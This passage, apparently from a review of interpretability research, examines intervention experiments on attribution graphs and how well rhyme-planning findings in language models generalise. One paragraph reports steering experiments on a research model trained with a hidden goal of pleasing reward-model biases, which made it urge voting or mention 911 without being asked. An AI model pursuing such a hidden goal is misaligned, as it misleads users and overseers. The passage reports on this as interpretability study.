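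where $y^{\ell}$ is the recorded MLP output, $a_s$ the feature's original activation and $d_s^{\,\ell}$ its decoder vector for layer $\ell$. The recorded output includes whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The experiment therefore changes the original model, although the direction of the change comes from the transcoder.

When both the attention patterns and the MLP outputs are held fixed, the direct effects on features that read within the patched layers must match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say this result comes "for free". The real tests are the indirect effects on later features and on the output.

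Lindsey and colleagues, who use the same method, describe two ways a graph can fail beyond the patched layers. Mechanisms the graph left out may overwhelm the direct effects it predicts, or the indirect effects may not exist in the original model. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and the patching method does not guarantee how they will change.

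The choice of $L$ matters because holding MLP outputs fixed also blocks indirect effects inside the patched range. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mainly through intermediate features such as "say _A", in layer 13 and later. A patch that ends very early leaves out much of what the "Analytics" features write, but extending it far past layer 13 prevents the intermediate features from passing on the change. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as they extended the patch.

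An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the patched range so that they can respond to the change. It captures the resulting effects within that range, but only as the replacement model computes them, and errors build up with each round of encoding and decoding. This makes it a poorer check on a graph that came from the same replacement model.

### How often the graph predicts the effect

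A graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off, measured using constrained patching. For each feature, the patch covered its own layer and the next two, a range that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. The method guarantees some of this agreement, because features that read from the residual stream within this range must respond to direct effects much as the graph predicts. The comparison also uses absolute sizes, so the correlation would not fall if a graph predicted an increase where the original model showed a decrease of the same size.

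Even so, the plots for three example prompts show few feature pairs with high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect, so a feature that ranks high in a graph is usually worth testing. But the correlation summarises a very large number of pairs on 20 prompts, and it cannot establish that a particular path exists, such as the one from the newline to the rhyme.

Arithmetic allows a more precise test because a graph can be used to predict a specific wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly through features for the last digits, 6 and 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95 with high confidence, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph showed a real pathway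 for the last digit but did not fully explain how the model used it.

### Interventions on the rabbit couplet

In their first experiment, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the text up to "His hunger was like a starving" and changed only the model's state at the newline. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyming sound, and injected features for other words and sounds. One injected feature, for "green", came from a separate poem where it had played the same role. These changes strongly affected the probabilities of the last word, as expected from the graph. Because the words in between stayed the same, this experiment tested only forward planning.

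The researchers then repeated the intervention at each position, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". It affected the last word only when applied at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so other positions held no plan to suppress, and the injection is the more informative part of the test. The same push towards "green" had no effect at the neighbouring words, so the result at the newline is unlikely to be due only to the size of the push.

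The result is less informative about where else the model could store a plan. Constrained patching keeps attention patterns fixed, so later positions can read an injected "green" feature only from places they already attended to. If the attention patterns had been free to change, later positions might have attended to a "green" feature injected at another word.

A test of backward planning has to leave the model free to choose the words leading up to the planned one. Lindsey and colleagues let the model continue from "His hunger was", and it wrote "a powerful habit", dropping the comparison as well as the word "rabbit". "Habit" was already a common ending in the unaltered lines, so the intervention shifted the model from one of its own candidates to another, as one would expect if both words were competing at the newline.

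The researchers also had the model write the whole second line from scratch under each intervention, 500 times per experiment. Suppressing or injecting a planned word changed the structure of the line as well as its ending. With 500 samples, a share of about 22 percent has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. The estimates are therefore fairly precise for this couplet, but more samples of it would not show whether the interventions have similar effects in other poems.

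For other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. If they tried both words on every poem, that makes 50 cases and 35 successes. A 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 56 to 81 percent, by Wilson's formula:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad \hat{p} = 0.7,\; n = 50,\; z = 1.96.$$

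This calculation treats the 50 cases as independent, but two cases from the same poem may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 25 independent cases, and the interval would widen to about 50 to 84 percent. Even about 50 percent is far higher than one would expect without the injection, since few lines of verse end in "green" or "rabbit".

The 70 percent is how often the line ended with the intended word, and the sample lines vary in how well they lead up to that word. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected, and both lines prepare for their endings. In a poem about a bot called Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to the colour. One line listed as a success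 for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near-synonyms.

Researchers can also sample whole continuations to test behaviour that no single token represents. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for reward-model biases in the model with a hidden goal. With those features suppressed, the share of continuations that mentioned 911 after the list of law schools fell from 42 to 6 percent, and the share that urged the user to vote fell from 56 percent to zero. The graph covered only the token "Remember", but the intervention tested its explanation on all the text that followed.

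### The "a" and "an" experiment

Hanna and Ameisen tested planning over the shortest distance their definition allows, using a noun that is the second token after the prompt. Each of their 458 prompts describes a profession or an object, as in "Someone who handles financial records is", and follows one solved example of the format. The expected noun takes "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105.

All the Qwen-3 models tested wrote "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. A model could do this without looking ahead, because "a" is much more common than "an", so the "an" cases are the real test of whether it does. The two smallest models always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right.

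The researchers used a fixed rule to find planning features, which kept them from picking only those that gave good results. A feature qualified if it was active at the final "is" and met one of two conditions. Either it promoted the expected noun or the beginning of that noun, or the noun occurred in at least five of the ten texts on which the feature was most active. They then ran two interventions:

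- **Ablation:** on prompts where the model had chosen the right article, they set the planning features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell when it was "an", but hardly changed when it was "a".
- **Boosting:** on prompts where the model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features' activations by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where it was correct, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got these cases wrong. Again there was almost no effect on "a".

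The asymmetry makes sense if a model writes "a" by default and needs to know the noun only to choose "an". It also means the experiment gives no evidence of planning when the model writes "a".

The mid-sized models seem to fail because the plan is weak or absent. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". Boosting the few active features could make up for the missing ones, so the later steps from noun to article were apparently in place.

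As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen features from those active at the last position. Switching these features off occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help. This shows that boosting arbitrary active features does not produce "an". However, the control matches only the number of features changed, not the total size of the change. A stricter control would boost the features for a different noun by an equal amount.

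A rival explanation involves no planning. The decoder vector of the "accountant" feature might happen to resemble the direction that raises the logit of "an". If other features raised "a" and "an" equally because the sentence needed an article, this resemblance would be enough to make the model write "an", even though it never used "accountant" to work out which article it needed.

If this account is right, the planning features should work just as well when nothing else in the model can respond to them. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. Ablation did much less harm, and boosting made the right article less likely about as often as it made it more likely. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through later steps, probably the "say an" features in the graphs.

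They also offer a less convincing argument. When they boosted the same planning features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as more evidence that the features do not directly make the articles more likely. But the rival account also applies only where the context calls for an article, and many points in a story do not call for one, so that account could predict much the same result.

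The model may instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, so that writing "an" just begins the noun. Hanna and Ameisen reply that similar interventions worked on sentences about animals, such as "there is 1 dog left". The number determines the verb in these sentences, and ablating or boosting the number features changed the probability of "is". The 360 sentences combine different numbers with ten kinds of animal, so it's much less plausible that the model stores each ending as a unit.

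Interventions can also reveal a step that is missing from the graph. Chinese nouns are preceded by measure words, roughly like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, the graphs contained features for the nouns but often none for the particular measure word. Hanna and Ameisen swapped the noun features of one sentence for those of another, and at best the model switched to the expected measure word in 52 percent of swaps. When they froze the other features, the effect was about half as large. This difference is evidence that later MLP layers help select the measure word in a way the transcoders failed to represent.

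### Large pushes and chosen layers

Researchers often have to change features far beyond their normal values to affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues usually found that setting features to zero was not enough, so they reversed them instead. In the acronym prompt, multiplying "say _A" by −1 did little, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject synonym features at six times their natural strength to make the model treat a request for an antonym as a request for a synonym. In the Dallas prompt, features for places that are not US states also needed stronger injection than features for California. Such large changes may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

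Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need large pushes because the selected features capture only part of the mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state at the newline contributes 10 units to "rabbit", 6 from features a researcher has found and 4 from features or errors the researcher has missed. Setting the known features to zero leaves 4 units in place. Reversing them gives −6 + 4 = −2, which is close to removing the whole contribution. This explanation is plausible, but researchers don't know how large the missing part is, so they can't tell whether a given push removes the plan or overshoots.

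The results themselves are some evidence that the interventions did more than disturb the model arbitrarily. The intervention that changed the couplet when applied at the newline had no effect at other positions, and the lines it produced were grammatical and had the expected endings. The synonym features took over at about four times their natural strength in English, French and Chinese, and an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to have the same threshold in all three languages. But these checks support the direction of an effect, not its size, so a strong response to a sixfold injection is a poor guide to how much the feature matters at its normal strength.

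Ameisen and colleagues typically try several end layers for a patch and use the one with the largest effect. Searching is useful because a patch that is too short or too long hides real effects, but reporting only the largest effect makes the typical effect seem larger than it is. The search is less likely to produce a false result as specific as a switch from "rabbit" to "habit", because it looks for a large effect and not for a particular new word.

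Interventions on groups of features are also coarse, because researchers usually change a whole group, or supernode, and check whether other supernodes and the output move in the right direction. Success is evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't confirm the role of any single feature or the exact weight of any edge. Lindsey and colleagues at least chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs make much finer predictions than these experiments test, and that ideally they could predict how any feature affects any other at any layer.

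### Injected plans and the role of the transcoder

Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so a model completing a couplet about moonlight would be unlikely to plan either word. If researchers place one of them at the newline and the model ends its line with it, this shows that later computation can use a word placed there, but not how often the model puts one there itself. Suppression is better evidence on that point because it removes something the model produced unaided. The two tests support each other in the carrot couplet, where the model formed the "rabbit" features itself and removing them changed the line.

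The features in all these experiments come from a transcoder, which may misrepresent the model's computation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the effects still appear in the original model's output. If the transcoder misrepresented the computation, many of the predicted effects should fail to appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that interventions leave the problem "reduced and not removed", because the researcher still uses the transcoder to choose and label the features.

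Even if the transcoder is badly wrong, the experiment therefore shows that adding a certain vector at the newline changed the last word. The claim that the vector represents "rabbit" also requires the label to be correct, and the claim that it works through "say rabbit" features requires the graph to be correct.

Maar and colleagues avoid the transcoder altogether. They average the model's activity at one position over 85 first lines that share a rhyme, do the same for another rhyme, and add the difference to the model's state at that position in a new poem:

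$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}}\right).$$

A factor of 1 often worked, but 1.5 or 2 gave more consistent results, perhaps because a larger change makes up for errors in estimating the direction. These factors are much smaller than the fivefold and sixfold boosts of transcoder features. Like Ameisen and colleagues, however, they chose the layer and position that gave the largest intended effect.

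They applied the same method to questions with one-word answers, such as "an eye" or "a heart". Pushing the model's internal state at the question mark towards the other noun changed how often the model gave that answer, and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the matching direction in all 23 models they tested. This is evidence, obtained without a transcoder, that a coming noun can influence the article before it. The method doesn't show the steps in between, which the graphs add.

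A newer method also works without the transcoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to turn the description back into an activation. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations as it writes a couplet show it planning to end the rhyme with "rabbit".

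According to Šekrst and Geld, the researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the model's state at the line break, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The steered model ended the line in "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld discuss a similar experiment, in which researchers changed a description of which numbers earned a reward. They suggest that the model may respond to such an edit much as it would to an instruction in the prompt. If so, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the task or a leaning towards one output. The same doubt applies to "mouse" and "green". It matters less for forward and backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define them, because their definitions require only that a representation has certain effects.

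### What each test can establish

| Test | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress features at one position, with the later text fixed | The model's own state there helps to cause the final word | Whether that state shapes the words in between |
| Inject features for another word | Later computation can turn such a state into that word | Whether the model would form that plan unaided |
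| Repeat the change at other positions | The effect depends on the position and not only on the size of the push | Whether other positions could hold a plan if attention were free to change |
| Change the state, then sample the whole line | The state also affects the words in between | Whether those words lead up to the new ending |
| Freeze all other features during the change | If the effect shrinks, it normally passes through later steps | Which features carry out those steps |

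A negative result is harder to interpret. Hanna and Ameisen tried the article test in Spanish, where the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the gender of the noun that follows, and the interventions had little effect. They attribute this mainly to a lack of active planning features. Those features may be lacking because the models did not plan, or because the transcoders missed the features involved in planning.

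Maar and colleagues test whether new wording leads up to a new ending. They take a second line that the model wrote, remove its last word, and ask the model to complete it without the first line. The model then has no earlier line to rhyme with, so if it still tends to choose a word with the intended rhyme, the wording of the second line must favour that rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues published examples of the lines that Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote around "green" and "habit", but no measurement of this kind, so their evidence that the new words prepare for the new ending comes only from reading the lines.

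## Judging how far selected examples generalise

The rabbit couplet passed its intervention tests, but it is a single poem, and Lindsey and colleagues chose it partly because they could make sense of its graph. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

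### What an existence proof licenses

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs. The existence of one even prime, 2, is enough to refute the claim that all primes are odd, but it doesn't show how many even primes there are. Similarly, the couplet refutes the claim that language models always improvise their rhymes. Even if the next 99 poems showed no planned words, Claude 3.5 Haiku would still have planned this one.

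One couplet cannot show that the model usually plans its rhymes, because that is a claim about a rate. Lindsey and colleagues make such a claim when they write that the model "often" activates features for candidate words before it writes the line. The support for "often" is the figure of about half, so that figure deserves as much attention as the famous example.

The researchers tried to run their interventions only after choosing a case. This protects against a wrong explanation of the chosen prompt, but not against the prompt being unusual.

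Existence proofs also cannot show that a mechanism is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing dangerous in a model with their methods would be very modest evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed the problem. A graph without planned-word features is likewise weak evidence that the model had no plan.

### What "about half of the poems" allows

Suppose the model plans in a share $p$ of poems, and the method detects a plan in a share $d$ of the poems that have one. If the method never reports a plan that isn't there, the share of poems with detected plans is

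$$p\,d = 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.5}{d}.$$

If the method finds every plan ($d = 1$), the model plans half of its poems. If it finds 80 percent of plans, the model plans 62.5 percent of its poems, and if it finds only half, the model plans all of them. Finding plans in half of the poems therefore fits any planning rate from 0.5 to 1. Lindsey and colleagues mention an explanation for each end of this range: the model may not always plan (the low end), or the transcoder may have no features for some planned words (the high end).

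False positives widen the range downwards. If the method also reports a plan in a share $f$ of the poems that have none, then

$$p\,d + (1-p)\,f = 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.5 - f}{d - f}.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, the model would plan only a third of its poems. False positives are plausible, since a poem's subject alone might activate the feature for a word. Intervening on each poem would catch many of them, but it takes more work than looking for the feature.

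Testing more poems also makes the estimated success rate more precise. Five successes in ten poems give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 76 percent, while 50 in 100 give one of about 40 to 60 percent.

Selecting poems by whether their graphs are readable could further distort the estimated share that are planned. In an invented example, a model plans 30 percent of its poems. Researchers can read the graphs for 60 percent of the planned poems, in which a few features at the line break account for much of the output, but for only 15 percent of the improvised ones. Readable graphs then make up $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.15 = 0.285$ of the total, and $0.18 / 0.285 \approx 63$ percent of them show planning, about twice the true rate.

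One way to estimate $d$ is to test the same poems with a method that needs no transcoder. If lines without detected plans lead up to their rhymes as strongly as lines with detected plans, the transcoder is probably failing to detect some plans.

### Four studies that start from a set of prompts

Researchers working on open models have since used sets of prompts and fixed criteria instead of a single example. Their results differ on how common planning is.

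| Study | Models | Material | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 985 first lines; graphs for up to 100 couplets per model | Changing rhyme features changes the rhyme, and the new wording makes that rhyme easier to reach | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | 60 coding tasks and the carrot couplet | A feature promotes a later token, and suppressing it changes the text on the way there | 13 tasks planned, 11 improvised, 36 unclassified; couplet improvised |
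| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | 1,050 first lines from 10 rhyme families | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the words before it | Works in every model at the last word, but strongly at the newline in only two sizes |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | 1,200 couplets for probes; 5 pairs of prompts for replacing states | Replacing the state at a position redirects the rhyme | Newline matters only in Gemma-3-27B |

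#### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write first lines on 43 topics instead of using published poems, which a model might have memorised. Five smaller Qwen-3 models then wrote second lines, and a program checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent counting near rhymes such as "craze" and "page".

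The researchers built graphs only for couplets that rhymed, which is reasonable because a graph for a failed rhyme cannot explain a successful one. The mechanism they found therefore describes the successful couplets, which were about six in ten in the best model.

To test forward planning, the researchers reversed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line, at three times their normal strength, and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times normal strength. They found these strengths by trial and error. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, a fair result for models that often fail to rhyme even without intervention. The rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so the true effect could be larger.

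To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line and asked the steered model to finish each one. If the steered line's wording had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both.

Another comparison seems more favourable to planning. Without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme almost every time from the original wording, but only about 60 percent of the time from the steered wording. This could mean that the original wording set up the original rhyme, but the researchers point out that keeping only couplets that rhymed inflates the first figure.

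The researchers did find a few signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote the phrase "in the night". They used such features to steer the models on 100 openings from children's stories. They counted an output as adapted if it contained the intended word, stayed coherent and was reworded to fit that word. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10 percent of outputs met all three conditions.

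#### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 problems from a standard set of short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B could solve. Their pipeline labelled 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and gave the other 36 neither label. They left ambiguous cases out of their figures.

The apparent rate of planning depends on how one counts the 36 unlabelled tasks. Planned tasks make up 54 percent of the 24 labelled tasks but only 22 percent of all 60. If every unlabelled task also involved planning, the share would be 82 percent. The study is good evidence that one small model plans on some tasks and not on others, but it hardly narrows down how often the model plans.

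The researchers also tested the base model, the version without instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures were distributed at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six would be planned tasks is about 1.3 percent. The labels therefore probably reflect a real difference between the tasks, which might be planning, as Nainani and colleagues believe, or difficulty.

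At least one of their labels looks like a false positive. In a task about tetrahedral numbers (the numbers of balls in triangular pyramids), the correct formula contains the factor (n+2). The pipeline traced the plan for that "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. By that word, the model had read only that it was an expert programmer whose task was to write a function to find something, so the feature could not have represented a plan for the formula. Suppressing it still changed the answer. The case shows that a feature can pass both tests without being a plan, although later features in the same example may be genuine.

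A feature can pass these tests by chance more easily than it seems. Any later token can satisfy the first test, each circuit contains 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position, and the researchers then try a range of steering strengths. Nainani and colleagues found features that passed both tests even though only one of each feature's ten top tokens was related to the task.

#### Rhyme in 23 models

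Maar and colleagues had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes, such as "-ight" and "-ake". They kept 20 lines per rhyme for testing. Each model then wrote 50 second lines for every test line, or 1,000 per rhyme.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. All but the weakest rhymers produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. Even without steering, every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance when it had to finish its second line without the first. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal, at least in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

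Steering at the newline, by contrast, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. Features from sparse autoencoders fit this result. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the newline after the second, when the rhyme is already complete. In Llama 3.1 8B, where newline steering does not work, the corresponding feature is not specifically active on newlines.

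### Models, methods or definitions

The newline result is the best evidence of a real difference between models, because the same method gives different results for different models. Ma and Rui's result for Gemma-3-27B is consistent with this and comes from different couplets and a different intervention. Their main test used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the most effective layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent between pairs. But when they repeated the comparison using steering across ten rhymes on the largest model of each family, Gemma-3-27B again responded at the newline, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B did not.

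Size alone cannot explain the difference, because Gemma2 9B responds at the newline and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Tokenisation does not seem to explain it either. Ma and Rui's first lines end in a comma, which Qwen and Llama merge with the newline into one token, while Gemma keeps the two separate. But Maar and colleagues found the same contrast between Gemma and Llama, and the example lines they print have no comma at the end.

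Maar and colleagues report backward planning in Qwen3 and Hanna and Ameisen mostly do not, but their methods differ. In Maar and colleagues' test, the wording of the second line is the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and keep steering the model towards the new rhyme, and strong steering could hide a small contribution from the wording. Both results could be correct if Qwen3 prepares for its rhymes only slightly.

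With the first method, shared subject matter could look like planning. Lines that rhyme with "night" may often be about the night, so a second line on the same subject could end in "light" without any planning. The steered results are less open to this objection because the first line there has a different rhyme. But a steering direction averaged over many lines could still encode some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

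Much of the remaining disagreement comes from definitions. If a model responds to steering at the last word but not at the newline, Maar and colleagues say it plans forward, while Ma and Rui say it keeps referring back to the rhyme word as it writes. The two groups can therefore agree about what Llama does and still disagree about whether planning is universal.

How far an example generalises also depends on whether the planned item is a word or a sound. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features at the newline represent whole words, while the rhyme features in Qwen-3 represent sounds such as a vowel or a final consonant. Maar and colleagues used a single test prompt to try to steer two Gemma models towards a specific word ("light" or "night"). The intervention changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than they achieved when steering towards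 whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

This affects how to read the finding that Gemma-2 2B improvised on the carrot couplet. Nainani and colleagues accept a feature only if it promotes the later word itself, so a feature for the sound of "habit" could fail their test even if the model used it to plan. They also had only about 16,000 features per layer, or some 430,000 in all, compared with 30 million in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The difference between the Claude and Gemma results on this poem could therefore come from the models, the criterion or the features. A single couplet also isn't enough to show that a model always plans or never does.

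Hanna and Ameisen expect a model to learn to plan for common tasks where planning improves its predictions, and think the ability may not transfer to other tasks. If they are right, how often a model plans will differ between couplets, code, articles and other tasks, so no single rate will describe the model.

### Reading many graphs automatically

Researchers select examples partly because attribution graphs take a long time to read. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph. At that speed, reading a graph for each of the 985 first lines in the Qwen-3 study would take nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Researchers who can read only a few dozen graphs will naturally choose the promising ones.

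Birardi and Paulo's program groups features automatically. It tests each feature on four or five extra prompts that resemble the original but vary its concepts. It then uses fixed thresholds to classify the feature as representing a particular word, a broader concept or a relation, or as promoting a word in the output. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, the program placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A published human annotation of the same graph uses 21 features in five groups.

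The automatic groups worked about as well as the human ones. The researchers suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. With random features, it never did. The human groups covered only the Dallas side of each swap, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

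The program worked better on some kinds of question than on others. The researchers developed it on state capitals and then applied it unchanged to three other topics. Swaps succeeded in 73 percent of pairs for state capitals, 78 percent for book authors, 42 percent for company founders and 19 percent for painters' first names. Anyone who saw only the first two figures would greatly overestimate how well the method works on paintings.

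Even these success rates are best-case figures, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of feature groups, searched for a strength that worked, and reported the best result. They did the same with random features, which succeeded in at most 8 percent of pairs. The comparison is therefore fair, but the success rates would be lower for someone who had to choose the combination and strength in advance.

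*ADAG* (2026) clusters features by their inputs and their contributions to the output, and it keeps features with opposing effects apart. The "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break both get input from the rhyme sound but favour different endings, so a program that grouped features only by their inputs might merge the two candidate plans into one.

Automation can also introduce selection. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses the language model GPT-5 mini to group the 50 most influential features first, then assign the rest and refine the result. It instructs the model to produce a "cohesive" graph that highlights the main meaning of the prompt. Weak or isolated features stay ungrouped, as do features for grammar or structure unless they are central to the prompt. This makes the graph easier to read, but its coherence comes partly from the instructions. The rule about structure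 could even remove the mechanism of interest, because features that mark the end of a line are a large part of it in the Qwen-3 couplets.

None of these programs determines whether a model planned, and Birardi and Paulo tested theirs on factual recall. The programs would mainly help planning research by letting researchers process every prompt in a sample by the same rules and count the failures. Researchers would still have to choose the sample and the target token, and both choices matter equally.

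### How old the evidence is

The attribution-graph evidence for planning in Claude still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. The evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, planned a rhyme comes from natural language autoencoders, not an attribution graph.

The four studies of open models don't fill the gap, since all their models date from 2024 or 2025. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size within Qwen-3. They also suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage planning, because a model trained on its own output is affected by its own bad planning. It is therefore plausible that newer models plan more than these did, but this is only an extrapolation. The Gemma and Llama results also show that it is unsafe to assume a larger model stores its plan in the same place as a smaller one.

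### What a report should disclose

A reader can work out how far a planning result generalises only if the report gives the numbers behind the selection. The most useful ones are easy to record during the work:

- How many prompts the researchers tried, where the prompts came from, and whether anyone had looked at the graphs before choosing them.
- How many prompts they excluded and why, with separate counts for wrong answers, unreadable graphs and ambiguous cases.
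- Which criteria they fixed in advance, including what counts as a planning feature and how much the text has to change.
- How many layers, positions and strengths they tried for each intervention, and whether they measured the final effect on fresh prompts.
- What happened in the failures, with at least a few of them shown in the same detail as the successes.
- The exact model version and its release date.

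Suppose a team draws 100 poems at random. The graph is unreadable for 20 of them, shows no planned word for 40 and shows a planned word for the remaining 40. When the team suppresses the features for the planned word, the line changes as predicted in 30 of those 40 poems. It would be accurate to report that half of the readable graphs showed planning, but the full counts are more informative: 30 poems with a suspected plan that passed its test, 10 with a suspected plan that failed, 40 with no visible plan and 20 with unreadable graphs.

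## Following computation across many sampled tokens

A language model runs several hundred forward passes to write a page, and an attribution graph covers one of them. To combine separate graphs into an account of one extended computation, a researcher has to know what each pass uses from earlier passes. A pass can use only the tokens written so far and the internal states that the model computed at their positions.

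Attribution graphs for different tokens are easier to link through shared internal states than through the sampled tokens. The two graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet, for "like" and for "rabbit", both include the "rabbit" features at the line break. The word "like" is also the output of one graph and an input to the other, but the model sampled it from several possible words, and neither graph shows the line that would have followed a different word.

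Interventions can measure how much of an effect passes through states and how much through tokens. Take again the invented line with two possible openings, which have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. "Rabbit" then has a probability of 0.7 after the first and 0.2 after the second, or 0.50 overall. Suppose that boosting a feature at the line break now raises both the 0.6 to 0.9 and the 0.7 to 0.8, so that "rabbit" has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. Two more runs divide up this rise of 0.24:

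- Boost the feature only after the model has chosen its opening word as before. The probability is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, so later passes that read the state directly account for 0.06.
- Boost it only while the model chooses the opening word. The probability is 0.65, as in the earlier example, so the changed wording accounts for 0.15.

The remaining 0.03 arises only when both happen together. Hanna and Ameisen define backward planning in terms of the part of the effect that runs through the wording. Nainani and colleagues measure the total effect, because they steer the model at one position and let it rewrite everything after that. Lindsey and colleagues tested the couplet both with its words fixed and with the whole line rewritten, but did not divide the effect in this way.

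### What a stored state can hold

The text so far completely determines the stored states. Each position reads only from itself and earlier positions, so the state at position $j$ in layer $\ell$ is a fixed function of the tokens up to that point:

$$h_j^{\ell} = F^{\ell}(x_1, \dots, x_j).$$

If someone deletes the stored states, running the same network on the same text recreates them, apart from rounding differences. A model therefore can't choose "rabbit" at random at the line break and store that choice without it appearing in the text. The state there can favour one ending, but any random choice happens when the model samples a token, which then appears in the text.

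In the couplet example, all 500 sampled lines started from the same state at the line break, but only 22 percent of them ended in "rabbit". After "His hunger was like a starving", the probability of "rabbit" was 81 percent. Choosing those six words therefore added $\log_2(0.81/0.22) \approx 1.9$ bits of information in favour of "rabbit", and choosing the last word added the remaining 0.3 bits. If the software always picks the most probable token, these choices add no information in this sense, because the prompt already determines the whole reply.

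Written tokens also matter because of the order of the layers. An attention head in layer 20 can read what earlier positions held when they entered layer 20, but not what layer 30 later computed there. Information in stored states can therefore only move up through the network, passing through each layer at most once however many tokens it crosses. A written token is processed from the first layer again. In a model with 48 layers, a calculation that needs more than 48 consecutive layers therefore has to pass through the text, though not necessarily in words a reader would recognise as an intermediate result. A simple goal, such as a rhyme, needs far fewer steps and can stay in the stored states.

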